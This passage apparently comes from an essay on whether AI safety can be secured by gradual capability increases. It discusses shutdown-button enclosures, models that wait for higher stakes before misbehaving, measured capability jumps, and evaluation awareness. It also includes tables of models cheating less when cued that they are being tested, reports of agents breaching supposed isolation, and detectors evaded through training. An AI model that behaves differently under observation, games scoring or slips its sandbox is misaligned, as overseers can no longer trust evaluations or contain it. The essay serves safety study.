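Conitzer explores an unusual remedy, in which the system's main goal is to be shut down and its ordinary work is the second choice. The system runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure within a strong one, with a shutdown button between the two. Any ability that would worry the developers should be enough to escape the weak enclosure. A system that became too capable would then reach the button and switch itself off, while a less capable one would give up and do its work.

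Conitzer also lists what a proof of safety would have to assume. As an illustration, suppose hacking skill runs from 0 to 10, a model is dangerous at 8, and the weak enclosure holds any model below 5. The proof needs four things:

- Every dangerous ability has a lower level at which the system can already leave the weak enclosure, as 5 is for hacking here.
- The developers build a model between 5 and 8 and finish testing it before they try a stronger one.
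- That model leaves the enclosure and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger models.

Under these assumptions, nobody builds a model with a hacking skill of 8, because a model between 5 and 8 would have shut itself down first and ended the series. The proof fails if development jumps from 4 to 9, or if a model at only 4 is dangerously persuasive and the enclosure has no exit that persuasion can open.

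Conitzer presents the theorem mainly to show how much one has to assume. Stepwise expansion in general needs nearly the same assumptions, except that evaluators must notice an early warning, which takes the place of the button being pressed. The last assumption is about people, who might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the weak enclosure and carrying on. Conitzer worries that developers would do this repeatedly until they reached a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated.

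### Why gradual steps still help

Even if safe behavior at one level doesn't guarantee it at the next, raising the stakes gradually is safer than raising them all at once. Suppose a flaw makes the assistant misdirect any payment above $3,000. If the shop starts with a $20 limit and doubles it at each step, the flaw first shows when the limit reaches $5,120, and the first wrong payment can't exceed that. If the shop went straight to $1 million, it could lose that much on one payment.

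Developers also learn from early failures what to test for, as OpenAI did in the trial of its long-running model. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn useful things from weaker systems. But he doubts that they can foresee all the later problems, reproduce them early in the right form and find fixes that still work on the stronger system.

This disagreement depends partly on whether flaws have fixed triggers. A flaw that appears only above $3,000 will show up when the limit passes that amount, but a system that plans ahead can wait for a higher limit before misbehaving. Suppose it could steal the full amount of its current limit once before the shop dismissed it. If the next step would double the limit, waiting for it has the higher expected gain whenever the chance of approval is above 50%. If the next step would raise the limit by only 10%, that chance must be above 91%. Small steps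 with a serious check at each one therefore make waiting less attractive, though a system with a perfect record may still have good reason to expect approval.

Another reply is that language models learn most of their concepts in pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes them good at pursuing long-term goals. A model might therefore have a sound concept of honesty before it has any use for dishonesty. But later training may most strongly change the concepts closest to the model's goals, which are the ones that safety depends on.

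*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, disputes that a system must think like a person to be reliable in new situations. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, such as when someone alters an image to fool them, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training. AI systems with strange motives might be reliable in the same sense. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human system from seizing power. A single wrong decision about whether to seize power could be irreversible, unlike a rare mislabeled image.

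Many people who doubt the strategy agree that small steps are safer than a leap, but they doubt that developers will be able to take small steps, because capability may jump or competitors may push them to move faster.

### How large the steps were in 2026

The best-measured jump is in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

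The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations were 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported an uneven gain. The model continued an existing trend of improvement on separate hacking challenges but made significant progress on simulated attacks with many steps.

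Because the result was seven months ahead of trend, an operator's safety plan based on past progress would have been seven months late for this one skill. Epoch AI notes that outsiders had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, so a good part of the jump came between two versions of the same model. Developers can make some steps smaller by stopping to test such intermediate versions, though this takes time.

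Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures OpenAI had published on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. By this measure, a company that tested one new model a year in 2024 would now have to test one about every seven weeks to keep its steps the same size. The measure covers only one company's code, and particular skills may still change suddenly while it falls steadily.

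### Harder to measure

Taking small steps also requires knowing how large each step is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report on time horizons (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that step size is becoming harder to measure. A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview, for example, looked similar to GPT-5.5 on several hacking tests because both scored close to the maximum. The gap became obvious only when researchers built harder tests.

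As models neared the limit of what METR's older tasks could measure, METR's results also came to depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The November update added longer and harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, then examined how uncertainty about the time people need for each task affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. At the measured rate of progress, time horizons take more than four months to grow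 by a factor of 2.3.

Tasks that call for judgment are harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This skill matters for the induction because a model that can design good tests of AI systems is probably also good at recognizing them.

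A series of modest comparisons, each only between a model and its predecessor, may also fail to reveal a sudden change before it happens, a concern Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's next biological threshold, but wants the company to state what result would cross it.

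### Models that recognize tests

A clean record is weaker evidence if the model knew that someone was testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits. For each audit transcript, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice.

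| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Suppose auditors find no misconduct in 1,000 transcripts of Mythos 5.2. If they discard the 43% in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, 570 remain, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misconduct rises from about 0.3% to about 0.5%. This loss is modest if the discarded transcripts are typical, but if the model mostly recognizes the tests with the highest stakes, the auditors lose the evidence they need most.

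The figures don't show that the model would have behaved worse without this awareness. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Awareness could make a model more careful, or more reckless because it believes the consequences aren't real. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

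One estimate comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which took a programming task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both cases. But an evaluator who used only the version with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five, while the same mistake would have made little difference for Fable 5.1. A testing method that works for one model can therefore give misleading results for the next.

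peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the experiment changed one sentence in one environment. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, without any intention on the model's part to deceive. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. On an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring, however, it did exploit the flaws. peralice's provisional conclusion is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

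### Boundaries that were not where developers thought

The induction also assumes that developers know what the system can do at its current level. Incidents in 2026 showed that they sometimes didn't. METR investigated after the July break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI also reported a breach of its own research infrastructure during evaluations on July 19.

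Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In both cases, developers believed a model was working within certain limits when it was not. A record of safe behavior inside a sandbox is hard to interpret if the sandbox was partly open, because the record leaves out what the model did outside it. The induction then lacks its first requirement, a present system known to be safe.

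The incidents also support the case for gradual steps, because the failures came to light while the damage was still limited and both companies changed their practices. Anthropic had already revised its view of the risk by September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A working strategy should produce this kind of revision after bad news, though Anthropic still released the model.

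### Evidence about levels nobody has tested

More clean runs can't remove doubt about how a system will behave at higher stakes, so developers need evidence that would differ between a safe system and one that is waiting for higher stakes to misbehave. One option is to give a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, as peralice did, and measure how much its behavior changes. A small change is some evidence that the model's safe record will carry over to the next level, while a large one is a reason not to count its clean runs. The method covers only the signs that experimenters think to vary.

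Another option is to raise the apparent stakes in simulation. The shop could give its assistant simulated invoices for $200, $2,000 and $20,000 and compare the error rates. If the rate rises with the amount, the shop has a warning before any real money is at risk. A flat rate is reassuring only if the assistant believes the larger invoices are real, and a simulated chance to escape human control is much harder to make believable than a simulated invoice.

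Reading a model's internal states could in principle reveal a flaw that has not yet affected its behavior. Return to the assistant with a 10% chance of a flaw that appears only at high stakes. Suppose a tool detects such flaws 80% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound systems. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

One such reading would be stronger evidence than any number of clean runs on small claims. However, the 80% is hard to establish. Researchers can plant known flaws in a model and count how many the tool finds, but a flaw that arises naturally in a more capable model may look different inside. Researchers would then have to rely on the tool's record carrying over to the new level, as they already do with the model's record.

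Yudkowsky was pessimistic about such tools in 2022, when he wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large models. Anthropic's audits show progress since then, because they connect a particular internal state to particular choices. The audits still depend on a judge's interpretation of the readings. It is also probably easier to detect that a model recognizes a test than to detect a plan it has had no occasion to carry out.

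Yudkowsky also warned against training a model on what such a detector finds. Suppose training can produce 100 harmful ways of thinking and the detector recognizes 90 of them. If developers penalize every detection, training will favor the other ten, and the detector will find nothing in a model that is still harmful. Developers can avoid some of this by keeping a separate detector that they never use in training. But if they change the model each time this detector flags it and keep the first version that passes, they are also selecting for harmful thinking that this detector misses, and a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.
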